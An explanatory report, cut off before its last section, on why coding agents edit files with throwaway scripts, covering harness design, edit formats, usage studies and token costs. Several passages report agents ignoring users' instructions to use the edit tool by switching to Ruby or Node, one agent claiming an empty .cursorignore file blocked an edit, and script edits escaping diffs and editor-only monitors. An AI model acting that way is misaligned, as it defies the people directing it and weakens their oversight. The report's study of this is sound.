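# Why coding agents write throwaway scripts for simple file edits, and what this shows about tool use and delegation

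## How does a coding agent change a file?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by repeatedly reading files, running commands, changing code and reading the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The model itself produces only text, so it needs tools to change a file. Most agents have an edit tool, made only for changing files, and a shell, the text interface through which programmers run commands. The agent can also use the shell to change a file, by writing a short Python or shell program, running it once and discarding it. Agents often do this even for edits that look simple enough for the edit tool.

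### The agent loop

The model reads and changes files only through a harness, the software that offers the model its tools, runs its calls and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tool definitions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes the tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each such round is called a step, and steps repeat until the model produces a message instead of a tool call. The full record of steps is the agent's trajectory.

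Codex sends the whole conversation with every query, so everything the model writes and every tool result stays in the prompt for later steps unless the harness shortens the history. The amount of text kept in the prompt considerably affects the cost.

A tool call is only text until some program acts on it. *How to Build an Agent* (Ball, 2025) shows this without any tool software. Ball told Claude to reply with `get_weather(<location_name>)` when asked about the weather somewhere, then asked about Munich. Claude replied `get_weather(Munich)`, and Ball typed in the weather by hand. A harness automates Ball's half of the exchange. In Codex, the call arrives as JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with the tool's name in one field and its arguments in another. The harness parses and checks that text, then either runs the call or returns an error, so a malformed call changes nothing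 on disk.

The reply to the model's edit call is also just text, and it may be false. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. One of them, Agentless, has a mode in which every edit call gets the reply "File is successfully edited", whatever the call contained. Agentless collects the calls and applies them afterwards, so the model never sees the edited file.

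### Edit formats

Agents differ in the format the model has to use to express a change. To compare these formats, suppose a program has a setting called `timeout`, the number of seconds to wait for a reply, and its owner wants to rename it `timeout_s` to show the unit. The setting appears once in each of 12 files.

One common kind of edit tool replaces an exact string. The model writes a path, the old text and the new text:

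```json
{
  "command": "str_replace",
  "path": "src/client.py",
  "old_str": "settings[\"timeout\"]",
  "new_str": "settings[\"timeout_s\"]"
}
```

Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, requires the old text to match the file exactly, including whitespace and indentation. The harness makes the replacement only if it finds exactly one match. If it finds none, it returns an error; if it finds more than one, the error asks for more surrounding context. Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, applies the same rule but adds a `replace_all` option that changes every occurrence in the file. It also checks that the model has read the file during the conversation, though Anthropic has relaxed this requirement for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

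These checks guard against a model working from a wrong or outdated picture of the file. The harness built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It stores a hash (a short fingerprint of the contents) of each file the model reads, and refuses an edit if the file has changed since. After every edit to a Python file, it also runs a quick check for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports, and includes the findings in the edit's result, so the model sees them in the same step.

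A patch format describes a change as lines to remove and lines to add. OpenAI's version is `apply_patch`, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of the company's coding models, gives its full grammar. Two of the 12 changes would look like this:

```text
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: src/client.py
@@
-    wait = settings["timeout"]
+    wait = settings["timeout_s"]
*** Update File: src/server.py
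@@
-timeout = 30
+timeout_s = 30
*** End Patch
```

A minus sign marks a line to delete, a plus sign marks a line to insert, and a leading space marks a line kept as context. The `@@` marker opens a changed region, and the model can add text after it to help locate the region. Other headers create, delete or move a file. The format has no line numbers, so the harness must locate each change by matching the old lines against the file. In that respect it works much like string replacement, and Rombaut groups the two together. Under that grouping, five of the 13 agents independently arrived at this kind of interface.

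OpenAI's API also offers a slightly different version of the tool. According to OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, each call creates, updates or deletes one file, and the model can make several calls in a single response. The harness parses the diff, checks that the path stays inside the allowed directory, applies the change and returns "completed" or "failed", with a message if something went wrong. The developer decides whether one failed patch should undo the others.

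Rewriting the whole file is the simplest format to specify, because the model writes only a path and the complete new contents. The harness has no old text to match, so it can check little beyond whether the model has read the file it is about to overwrite. Claude Code's Write tool makes roughly that check. To add two characters to a 500-line file, however, the model must reproduce all 500 lines, and it might alter any of them by accident.

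*To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) describes a trade-off in editing files with patches. Conventional diff formats save tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because they cover only the changed parts. But their disconnected fragments look unlike ordinary code, which frequently makes the model's edits less accurate. Aider, another of the agents in Rombaut's study, addresses this by supporting 13 edit formats and choosing among them according to the model. It gives the model no callable tools and instead parses the edits out of the model's plain replies.

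To use a shell command, the model writes a single string, which the harness passes to the operating system. The string may be a one-line substitution with `sed`, a standard text-editing program, or a Python script of any length. The harness can still apply general safeguards. In the setup of Fan and colleagues, it blocks destructive commands such as `rm -rf` and `sudo`, and stops any command that exceeds its time limit, 120 seconds by default. It returns the program's printed output and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. But it does not treat the command as an edit and keeps no record of which files changed. If the model later wants to use the edit tool on one of those files, it has to read the file again first.

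The model then has to check the edit itself. A `sed` substitution that matches nothing normally prints nothing and returns the same exit code as one that worked. When Fan and colleagues gave agents only a shell, the tool description included the warning "Nothing validates your edits" and advice to read the file back after each change.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because a harness can recognise some simple commands. Claude Code, for example, counts a file as read if the model has viewed it with a plain `cat` or `grep` command. But it is much easier to recognise that a command displays one file than to work out what an arbitrary Python program will write.

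### Direct edits, rule scripts and batch scripts

A direct edit is a change the model makes through the edit tool by writing out the new text. The `timeout` task takes 12 direct edits, each with its own path, old text and new text. The model can make them in fewer than 12 steps by issuing several calls in one response, where the harness allows it, or by putting all 12 changes in a single patch in the Codex format. Either way, the model writes every replacement itself and the harness checks each one against the file.

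The other route is an ad hoc script, a short program written for one task. It comes in two kinds. A rule script states one rule and applies it wherever it matches:

```python
import re
from pathlib import Path

for path in Path("src").rglob("*.py"):
    text = path.read_text()
    path.write_text(re.sub(r"\btimeout\b", "timeout_s", text))
```

This program replaces the word `timeout` in every Python file under `src`. The `\b` marks are word boundaries, so the program doesn't change longer names such as `connect_timeout`.

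A batch script instead lists the replacements one by one and applies them in a single run:

```python
from pathlib import Path

edits = [
    ("src/client.py", 'settings["timeout"]', 'settings["timeout_s"]'),
    ("src/server.py", "timeout = 30", "timeout_s = 30"),
    # ten more entries
]

for name, old, new in edits:
    path = Path(name)
    text = path.read_text()
    assert text.count(old) == 1, name
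    path.write_text(text.replace(old, new))
```

Both scripts can produce the same 12 changed files, but they divide the work differently. In the rule script, the model writes a pattern and the computer finds the places to change, so the model never names the files. The same five lines would work for 12 files or 1,200, but they would also change places the model has never looked at. Suppose one file contains `subprocess.run(cmd, timeout=5)`. Here `timeout` is an argument name from Python's standard library, unrelated to the program's setting. The rule script would rename it anyway, and the call would fail the next time it ran.

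The model makes all 12 decisions before the batch script runs. The script gets longer with each edit and changes only the files on its list. It would leave the `subprocess` call unchanged, but it would also miss a thirteenth use of the setting if the model had overlooked it, which the rule script would catch.

Both scripts are delegated computation, meaning work that the model specifies in code and a computer carries out. With the rule script, the model delegates finding the places to change as well as changing them, whereas with the batch script it delegates only the mechanical work of opening each file, swapping the text and saving. The batch script is therefore closer to 12 direct edits than to a rule script, even though both scripts go through the shell and would look alike in a log that recorded only which tool the agent had called.

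The `assert` line in the batch script is a handwritten version of the edit tool's exactly-one-match rule. The script would run without it, and no harness described here would detect that it was missing. The edit tool's `replace_all` option applies one replacement throughout a file, but each call covers only one file, so the `timeout` task would still need 12 calls.

### Why the choice is a real one

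An agent with a shell can change files without a dedicated edit tool. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compares six sets of tools for coding agents. One set adds dedicated tools to a plain shell for searching, viewing, replacing and creating. The researchers describe these tools as only repackaging common shell actions, and they list a shell equivalent for each, such as `sed -i` or `perl` for replacing a string and `cat > file` for creating a file. Python adds little new capability either. The researchers inspected 100 actions by agents that could act only through Python code, and agents with only a shell could already do the equivalent of 97 of them, by direct command or by running a script.

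Some coding agents, such as mini-swe-agent, give the model a single tool, a bash shell, which it uses to read, search, edit and run code.

The edit tool cannot replace the shell because it cannot run a test suite and will not change some files. Claude Code's edit tool refuses to edit files with non-ASCII text in older encodings such as Windows-1252 or Shift-JIS. The error message tells the model to use a shell command that preserves the encoding or to ask the user.

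So when an agent has both, either route will usually produce the same finished file, and capability alone does not determine which one it takes. The routes still differ in what happens around the edit. Fan and colleagues note that removing their dedicated tools also removes the read checks, the tracking of changed files and the automatic diagnostics, so comparing the two setups measures the effect of the whole interface.

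OpenAI's documentation supports using either the patch tool or a script for a job like the `timeout` rename. The *Apply Patch* guide lists renaming symbols across many files among the tool's uses. The sample prompt in the GPT-5.3-Codex guide tells the model not to use `apply_patch` when scripting is more efficient, such as for a search and replace across a codebase.

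## How often do agents edit by script, and in what situations?

There is no good overall figure for how often coding agents edit files by script, though there is better evidence about when they do it. The closest thing to a direct count comes from a change OpenAI made to Codex in September 2025, and it covers three test tasks. Several larger studies measured something related, such as the share of actions that went through the shell, but didn't separate edits from other shell commands. Users' complaints describe particular cases in more detail.

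### OpenAI's count in Codex

On 30 September 2025 the Codex developer jif-oai committed change #3846, which altered the agent's prompt to stop it from editing files with Python scripts or "fancy commands". A copy of the commit message appears in *Agent IDE* (2025), a fork of the Codex code. The developer had tried the old and new prompts on these tasks:

- Rename `codex` to `meca_code`, working through the whole refactor file by file without asking for approval at each step.
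- Add a description to every function in the repository.
- Rewrite one file, `codex.rs`, in more idiomatic Rust, without touching any other file or leaving complaints from Clippy, a Rust code checker.

With the old prompt, about 22% of file edits used something other than a plain `apply_patch` call. With the new one, jif-oai found no such edits at first. According to a later note, the model ran the patch command through bash a few times, when it had less than 10% of its context window (the text it can take in at once) left. Those calls still seem to have used the patch format, which makes them closer to direct edits than to ad hoc scripts. If the 22% included calls like that, the share of edits made by script was lower.

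The true rate could also have been higher. The developer called the figure an estimate because it was hard to find all the creative ways the model had of editing files, and a search that misses some edits under the old prompt can miss them under the new one too. The commit message doesn't specify the model, the number of runs and edits, or whether a rule script that changes 50 files counts as one edit or 50.

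The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Two of the three tasks cover a whole repository, where a script saves the most typing, although the renaming task's instruction to go file by file probably discouraged scripting. A week of ordinary bug fixes might have given a very different number.

The change in the rate is more informative than the 22% itself. The share of edits made by script fell from roughly a fifth to almost none when only the prompt changed, which is a large drop even allowing for loose counting. A rate measured in one harness therefore partly reflects that harness's instructions and may not hold for the same model in another.

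### What OpenAI's prompts allow

Models sometimes edit by script because their prompt tells them to. The sample prompt in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex guide tells the model to try `apply_patch` for single-file edits, but allows other methods if the patch tool does not work well. It also tells the model not to use `apply_patch` for changes that another program generates, such as a `package.json` file or formatter output, or for jobs better suited to a script, like the `timeout` rename.

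Other lines in the same prompt are harder to reconcile with it. Under one, the model should prefer a dedicated tool over shell commands whenever such a tool exists, and `apply_patch` is listed as a dedicated tool. Under another, the model should avoid many tiny patches and batch related edits together. A single patch containing several changes would satisfy both lines, while a batch script would satisfy only the second. Still, a model that has to make eight related changes in one file could find some support in the prompt for either method.

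The instructions that Codex sent with GPT-5.4 were stricter. A Chinese-language tutorial on intercepting Codex's network traffic, *使用 mitmproxy 抓取 codex 数据包*, reproduces them. They require `apply_patch` for all manual code edits, forbid `cat` and other commands for creating or editing files, and exempt formatting commands and bulk edits. They also tell the model not to read or write files with Python when a simple shell command or `apply_patch` would do. Such a specific rule suggests OpenAI had seen models do this often enough to want to discourage it.

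OpenAI's guide to its newest models, *Using GPT-6.2*, covers writing style, task completion, coding style and frontend design, but has no rule on when to edit a file with a patch and when to use a script. It is a general guide for developers who use the API, so OpenAI may still give the models such a rule in Codex.

These exceptions complicate any count of scripted edits. A script that renames a symbol across a repository complies with both Codex prompts, but one that changes three lines in one file usually does not. The 22% figure from change #3846 doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of edit.

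### Why shell use is a poor measure of scripted edits

Researchers have much larger samples of which tools agents call. Fan and colleagues tested Mistral Medium 3.5 with a full set of dedicated tools as well as bash. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks to complete in a command-line environment. The model sent 40.4% of its workspace actions through bash on SWE-bench Verified and 71.9% on Terminal-Bench. It called the dedicated tools 31.4 times per task on SWE-bench Verified and 13.1 times on Terminal-Bench.

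The model and the harness were the same in both cases, so the kind of work strongly affected how much the model used the shell. But the percentages cover all shell use, not just edits, and the prompt told the model to run its tests through bash. An agent that makes every edit with the edit tool and runs the test suite after each one would still send at least half of those actions through the shell.

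A breakdown of actual commands shows how mixed shell use is. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) classifies 153,496 action commands issued by agents that work in a terminal. The most common types were:

| Command | Share of action commands | Effect on files |
|---|---:|---|
| `cat`, used to write | 29.2% | Creates a file or overwrites it |
| `python3` and `python` | 21.2% | Depends on the program |
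| `mkdir`, `chmod`, `rm` and `cp` | 19.3% | Creates folders; removes or copies files; changes permissions |
| `git` | 11.6% | Version control |
| `echo`, used to write | 4.5% | Writes text to a file |
| `sed` | 2.2% | Edits text by pattern |

About a third of the commands wrote text to files through `cat` or `echo`, and only 2.2% used `sed`. The study concludes that agents strongly prefer creating complete files to editing existing ones in place. Terminal tasks often ask for new files, which may partly explain this result, and the Python row could include many in-place edits. If an agent saves a short editing program with `cat` and then runs it with `python3`, the two commands are counted in the two largest rows, just as they would be if the agent had written a new program and tested it.

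The same difficulty affects the comparison of models in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied agents running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, on SWE-bench Verified. It compared tool use in three agents, OpenHands, SWE-Agent and MASAI. The frequency of bash use depended mainly on the agent and hardly at all on the model. OpenHands had fewer specialised tools and used bash more with either model.

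Running Python files was the most common use of bash in every setup, followed by changing directory, listing files and searching. But the GPT-4o setups ran Python more often than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet setups, and changed directory or listed files less often. Only two of the agents can be compared directly across both models, because trajectories for MASAI with Claude 3.5 Sonnet were not publicly available, so this is weak evidence for any general claim about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

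Most of that Python was probably not editing anything. Agents often write a small program to reproduce a bug before fixing it, and when OpenHands or SWE-Agent ran a new Python file, Ceka and colleagues counted it as one of these programs. They would have counted a saved editing script the same way. The researchers inspected trajectories by hand and confirmed that the files were bug reproducers, which suggests that saved editing scripts were uncommon in those runs. The check would have missed scripts passed to Python directly on the command line, because those are not saved as files.

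### Working back from the finished patch

Tracing each change in the finished patch back to the action that produced it reveals more. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) did this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* to study unnecessary changes, using data from 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, running in GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI. They took the edit tool calls from each successful trajectory, reapplied them to the original files and compared the result with the submitted patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the two matched exactly in 6,925 of 7,164 cases (96.7%).

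Scripts may have played a part in more than 3.3% of these patches, because the replay also accounted for files written by shell commands. For each such file, the researchers credited the last shell command that wrote to it and named it, then worked out the file's contents at that point by undoing the later edits. A patch made partly by script could therefore replay perfectly. The match rate also varied by model, from 99% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. The Luna models may have scripted more, but the study doesn't break down each model's mismatches by cause.

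The tracing worked less well on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Of 932 successful patches, 311 (33.4%) contained at least one block of changes that the researchers could not trace to a step. Shell writes that they cannot reconstruct leave such gaps, so the figure is consistent with more scripting on longer tasks. But this is weak evidence, because DeepSWE patches have about six times as many blocks as those on SWE-bench Verified, and so more chances to contain an untraceable one. The researchers could not trace 14.9% of individual blocks.

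*Before the First Edit?* (2026) looks more directly at shell writes while examining when guidance reaches a coding agent relative to its first edit. In 239 runs of the Pi agent, the log contained no edit that would have triggered the guidance, yet 136 of those runs had changed an existing Python file. The trajectories of 75 of these 136 runs contained a command that looked like a shell write and no successful call to the editor. Another 14 contained a successful editor call, and the remaining 47 fitted neither description.

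A later pass over 25 cases that were still unexplained found Python code for writing files in 24 of them. Nine of those 24 runs executed the code directly on the command line, 19 saved a helper script before running it, and four did both.

The 75 runs are 55% of the 136, but that is not a general rate. Runs are in this group because they lacked the usual sign of an edit, so shell writes were bound to be unusually common among them. A command that looks like a write may also have failed or had no part in the final patch. The firmest evidence is nine commands, in seven runs, where the agent read the same file immediately before and after the command and the text had changed. So agents do sometimes edit source files through the shell even when they have an editor, and a monitor that covers only the editor can miss those edits.

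### Bulk changes

Bulk changes are the best documented and least surprising situation in which agents edit by script. They made up most of the Codex test, and OpenAI exempts them from the patch tool in both prompts. For a mechanical rename, the model may use a script for the same reason a programmer would.

Users also describe large scripted changes that aren't obviously mechanical. In *Codex using Python to make edits to files*, a discussion on the Codex GitHub page, one user estimated that Codex made more than 80% of edits through Python and Bash. This user had asked for the built-in edit tool at the start of a session, but Codex still changed about 250 lines across seven files by other means. A script would have been reasonable if the changes were repetitive, but the comment doesn't describe them. The 80% is one person's impression, in a thread that attracted people with the same problem,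 so it isn't comparable to the 22% from OpenAI's test.

### Edits that follow a failure

Agents also script an edit after the edit tool has failed. The clearest example in *Before the First Edit?* is a run on an issue from Django, a Python web framework. The agent called the editor three times on `django/contrib/admin/utils.py` and got the same error each time, because its arguments did not have the structure the tool required. It then ran two `sed -i` commands on the file, and neither reported an error. The file had changed by the end of the run, though the log alone is not enough to prove that the first `sed` command changed it.

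This kind of switch is sensible, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex prompt explicitly allows it. In other cases the obstacle may not exist. In *Editing with code instead of tools*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports scripted edits with GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Pro in a January 2026 version. The agent sometimes said that `.cursorignore`, which lists files it should leave alone, blocked the edit, but the user had checked the file and found it empty. The agent often went back to the edit tool once the user pointed this out.

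### Small changes with no evident reason

The most puzzling reports concern changes that the edit tool should handle easily. *Agent is writing python scripts to modify code*, another Cursor thread, is about a version from late December 2025. The user wanted to change a few fields in a Pydantic model, a Python class that describes and checks data. The agent wrote a script called `fix_defaults.py` to make the changes, ran it and then deleted it. The user had chosen Cursor's "Auto" setting instead of a specific language model, so the report doesn't identify which one wrote the script. A member of Cursor's staff replied that the agent shouldn't need temporary scripts to modify code.

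Agents have kept editing by script across several generations of models. In September 2026, Mattzq reported in *Codex shows no diffs when files edited by python script* that GPT-6 Astra, at the medium reasoning setting, was editing files with Python run through bash. Mattzq noticed only because Codex showed no record of the changes. After building a workaround for Python, Mattzq found the model editing through Node, which runs JavaScript.

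Instructions from users have mixed results. One participant in the Codex discussion wrote "stop using python to edit files" in `AGENTS.md`, the file where Codex users keep standing instructions, and Codex started using Ruby. Banning one language leaves every other scripting language available, so the prompt in change #3846 may have worked better because it promoted a particular tool. But the Cursor user with the supposedly blocked file had also asked for the edit tools in standing instructions, and still had to remind the agent twice in the chat. Another Codex user reported that the problem stopped after switching from gpt-5-codex to gpt-5, both at medium reasoning. This suggests a difference between the models, but it is only one person's experience.

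None of these reports shows how common scripts are for small edits, and they leave out most of the trajectory. Someone who sees `fix_defaults.py` appear and vanish may have missed a failed edit call just before it, so some scripts that look unprovoked could be responses to a failure.

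## When does a script cost less than direct edits?

A script costs less when it replaces several direct edits that the agent would otherwise make one at a time. It saves nothing on a single edit. In the Cursor thread *Why does Cursor use `sed` for bulk code edits*, a user asked whether the agent used `sed` to reduce token use. A script would often use fewer tokens, mainly because it takes fewer steps and each step sends the whole history to the model again. The saving is much smaller if the agent batches its direct edits, or if the provider charges less for text the model has already processed.

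### How input tokens add up

Suppose the history is H tokens long when the agent starts editing. The first step sends those H tokens to the model, and each later step also sends the edits and replies made since. If each of n steps adds a tokens, the total input is:

```text
H + (H + a) + (H + 2a) + ... + (H + (n - 1)a)  =  nH + a × n(n - 1)/2
```

The first term is the original history, sent n times. The second is the text added at each step, which is sent again at every later step.

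The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so it dominates in long conversations. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives the example of a conversation that starts empty and adds 500 tokens per turn. Over 100 turns, it uses about 6 times as much input as one whose prompt the harness holds to 4,000 tokens, and over 200 turns, about 13 times as much. In a short run of edits midway through a session, the first term is usually far larger, so total input depends mainly on how many times the agent sends the old history.

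*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of running coding agents on SWE-bench Verified with eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Input tokens drove the cost, even with discounts for repeated text. Each model tried each task four times, and its more expensive attempts contained more repeated views and edits of the same file. The repetition may not have caused the extra cost, since a stuck agent will both spend more and keep returning to the same file.

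### Twelve edits, or one

The `timeout` task requires 12 changes in 12 files. If the agent starts with a history of 20,000 tokens and makes one edit per step, and each call and its reply together add 200 tokens, the total input is 12 × 20,000 + 200 × 66, or 253,200 tokens. Sending the original history 12 times accounts for 240,000 of those.

Suppose the model writes a 600-token batch script instead. The script prints 100 tokens of output, and the agent takes one more step to check the result. The first step sends 20,000 tokens and the second sends 20,700. The total is 40,700, about a sixth as much as with direct edits.

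The length of the script hardly affects this total. A 2,400-token script, the same length as all the direct edits combined, would bring it to only 42,500 tokens. The five-line rule script is well under 100 tokens, but it would still need two steps and about 40,000 tokens of input.

With these figures, the script uses fewer input tokens than direct edits once there are at least three edits to make. Two direct edits take 40,200 tokens, slightly fewer than the script and its check, while three take 60,600.

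A single direct edit takes one step and 20,000 tokens of input, and the edit tool checks the match as part of the call. A script needs the same path, old text and new text, plus code to open and save the file. If the agent checks the result in a separate step, the input doubles. It can avoid that by printing the changed line in the same command, and a one-line `sed` substitution may be no longer than an edit call, so at best the script costs about the same. Any extra reasoning about quoting or patterns adds to the cost. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) notes that users of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models pay for reasoning tokens even when they can't see them.

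### Batching direct edits

The 253,200 figure is for one edit per step. If the model makes all 12 edits in one response and then checks them in another step, the total input is 42,400 tokens, almost the same as for the script. A single Codex patch containing all 12 edits could match the script exactly if the patch and its reply were as short as the script and its output.

A replace-all option doesn't help with the `timeout` task, but it would reduce 12 identical changes in a single file to one call.

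Agents don't seem to batch tool calls often. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 real Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. The agents averaged 1.2 tool calls per step, with a median of one. These figures undercount batched edits somewhat, because one `apply_patch` call can contain many changes. The sessions also predate the current models, and the most common models in the sample were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Still, one call per step is a fair assumption for the agents in that sample.

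### Cheaper cached input

Providers can store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. This caching works well for agents because each step normally adds text only to the end of the history. If the harness changes something near the beginning, everything after that point is charged at full price. *Silent and Costly* (2026) reports that caching can cut the price of reused input to about a tenth and the delay by up to 80%. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that caching reduced the cost of agent sessions by 41% to 80%.

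Some discounts are now much deeper than a tenth. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of rereading processed text by 75% when it released Claude Fable 5.1, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and the price list from Google give these standard rates per million tokens for December 2026:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
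|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |

Storing text in the cache costs extra. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store new text for five minutes, and OpenAI charges the same for 30 minutes with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google adds an hourly storage fee of $0.50 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

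The estimates below show roughly what the `timeout` task would cost at Fable 5.2's prices. To make the comparison fair, every route ends with a check, for which the model writes 100 tokens. Each direct edit adds 200 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by the harness. The estimates with caching assume that the original 20,000 tokens are already cached when editing starts.

| Route | Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
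|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 edits, one per step | 13 | 275,600 | $2.26 | $0.13 |
| 12 edits in one response | 2 | 42,400 | $0.39 | $0.08 |
| One 600-token script | 2 | 40,700 | $0.35 | $0.04 |

Caching cuts the script's saving over one edit per step from $1.90 to about 9 cents, though the script still costs only a third as much. Caching also makes output length matter more, because each token the model writes costs 200 times as much as a cached token. The script is cheaper than the batched edits mainly because the model writes 700 tokens instead of 1,300.

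For the same reason, failed scripts are relatively expensive. Each time a failure makes the model rewrite the whole script, it adds about 3.5 cents, so the third such failure would eliminate the saving compared with making 12 separate edits.

The history in a real session is often much longer than 20,000 tokens. In the median step recorded by Zhu and colleagues, the model reread 119,000 cached tokens and wrote 214. At Fable 5.2's prices, rereading that much costs 2.4 cents, so 11 extra steps would add about 26 cents. They would also add about 34 seconds, based on Zhu and colleagues' estimate that Codex waited 3.1 seconds per step for the model's first output.

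Across all the sessions, cached history made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. These figures assume the older discount of roughly 90% on cached input. The cached share would have been about 42% if cached input had cost a twentieth of the normal price, as it now does for Opus 5.5, and about 27% at Fable 5.2's rate of a fortieth. Extra steps therefore cost less than they did in early 2026, but are still a substantial part of the bill.

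A series of edits is also likely to get the cache discount almost every time. *TraceLab* found that 95.7% of its agents' input came from the cache, and that most misses happened when a person took so long to reply that the stored text expired. An agent making one edit after another rarely pauses that long.

### Schmid's four-file rename

Phil Schmid regularly rebuilds an agent harness from scratch, and in his latest version he removed every tool except bash and a viewer for images and other media. Schmid (2026), in *How Foundational Models Became Superhuman in Bash*, gives a simplified example from one of his agents. A single shell command changes a payment program to use the name `amount_cents` instead of `amount`, in four files, and then tests the result. It works like this:

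1. A Python program lists each replacement, with its file, the old text, the new text and the number of matches to expect.
2. The program reads each file and counts the matches. If a count is wrong, it reports the expected and actual numbers and stops.
3. It makes the replacements in memory, and writes the files only after every count has passed.
4. The shell then formats the code, checks it for common mistakes and type errors, runs three test files and prints a summary of the changes.

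This is what this report calls a batch script. A rule script would have worked poorly here because the model has to decide what each place needs. The function's parameter changes from `amount` to `amount_cents`, but one of its callers changes from `order.total` to `order.total_cents`, and the tests change from a bare `1200` to `amount_cents=1200`.

Counting everything before writing anything is an improvement on the batch script for the `timeout` task shown earlier. That script saves each file as soon as its own count passes, so a mistake in the seventh entry would leave six files changed and six unchanged. The main part could follow Schmid's order instead:

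```python
pending = {}
for name, old, new in edits:
    text = pending.get(name) or Path(name).read_text()
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        raise SystemExit(f"{name}: wrong number of matches")
    pending[name] = text.replace(old, new)

for name, text in pending.items():
    Path(name).write_text(text)
```

Schmid's example, at least in its simplified form, doesn't set bash to stop when a command fails. If a count is wrong, the Python program exits without changing anything, but bash still runs the formatter and the tests on the old code. The command's exit code comes from its last part, the summary of changes, so it can indicate success even when a test has failed. The agent has to read the printed output to notice the failure.

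With an edit tool, the same job would take five calls, using replace-all for the text that appears twice in the test file, and then a shell command for the checks. Under the earlier assumptions, that is six steps and 123,000 input tokens if the agent makes one call at a time, or two steps and 41,000 tokens if it batches the edits. Schmid's agent needs one step, which would use 20,000 tokens under the same assumptions. It avoids the second step by putting the edit and its checks in the same command, which an edit tool can't do.

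Removing the edit tool also shortens the prompt slightly. The edit tool's definition takes up 974 tokens with Anthropic's recent models, compared with 325 for the bash tool. An agent with both tools sends both definitions whichever one it uses.

Schmid also compared a shell-centred setup with one that had separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching. He reports that the shell-centred setup did as well or better on the same tasks under the same conditions. But he published no figures, and his essay doesn't name the models or give the number of tasks, so the result is hard to weigh. A few months earlier, he had advised against using commands such as `cat` and `sed` in place of dedicated tools. He now thinks models have become much better at writing small editing programs, and that the harness can provide many of the safeguards that once came with the tools.

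### A benchmark of five editing strategies

Aksan, in *I Benchmarked 5 File Editing Strategies for AI Coding Agents*, does give figures. The test covered files of 378 and 1,053 lines, with 5 or 10 changes to each, for 20 scenarios in all. These are the results for 10 changes to the longer file:

| Strategy | Tokens | Time | Tool calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shell script using `sed` | 7,000 | 10 s | 2 |
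| Patch file | 8,500 | 12 s | 2 |
| Direct edits, top to bottom | 25,000 | 65 s | 11 |
| Direct edits, bottom to top | 25,000 | 65 s | 11 |
| Rewriting the whole file | 43,000 | 50 s | 2 |

The times support the idea that each extra step adds noticeable time. The direct edits, the script and the patch all took about five or six seconds per call. Rewriting the file was slow despite needing only two calls, because the model had to write out all 1,053 lines.

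The token counts are less useful because they don't seem to include the history that the agent resends at each step. Rewriting the file means reading it once and writing it once, so a total of 43,000 tokens suggests that the file is about 21,000 tokens long. Making ten edits one at a time after reading the file would then send more than 200,000 tokens of input, but the table lists 25,000, which looks like one reading of the file plus about 4,000 tokens for the edits.

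If so, the script used fewer tokens because the agent didn't read the whole file, not because the script combined the edits. Its 7,000 tokens are too few to include a full reading, and Aksan says that the file's content never enters the token count with this strategy. An agent that had already read the file to decide what to change wouldn't save those tokens, and the script might even use more new tokens than the direct edits.

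The benchmark has other limits. Aksan's post doesn't name the model. It also doesn't give success rates, so a fast strategy could have been unreliable. Five strategies, two file sizes and two numbers of changes make exactly 20 combinations, which suggests Aksan ran each one only once. The round numbers may be estimates.

Aksan recommends direct edits for one or two changes, a script for six or more, and a script or patch for most cases in between. This roughly fits the `timeout` example, where the script began to save input at the third edit. Aksan also built an add-on for Claude Code that warns the agent after three consecutive edits to the same file and blocks it at five. The add-on discourages repeated direct edits, whereas OpenAI's September 2025 prompt change steered Codex towards its patch tool.

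## Why do agents choose a script when an edit tool is available?

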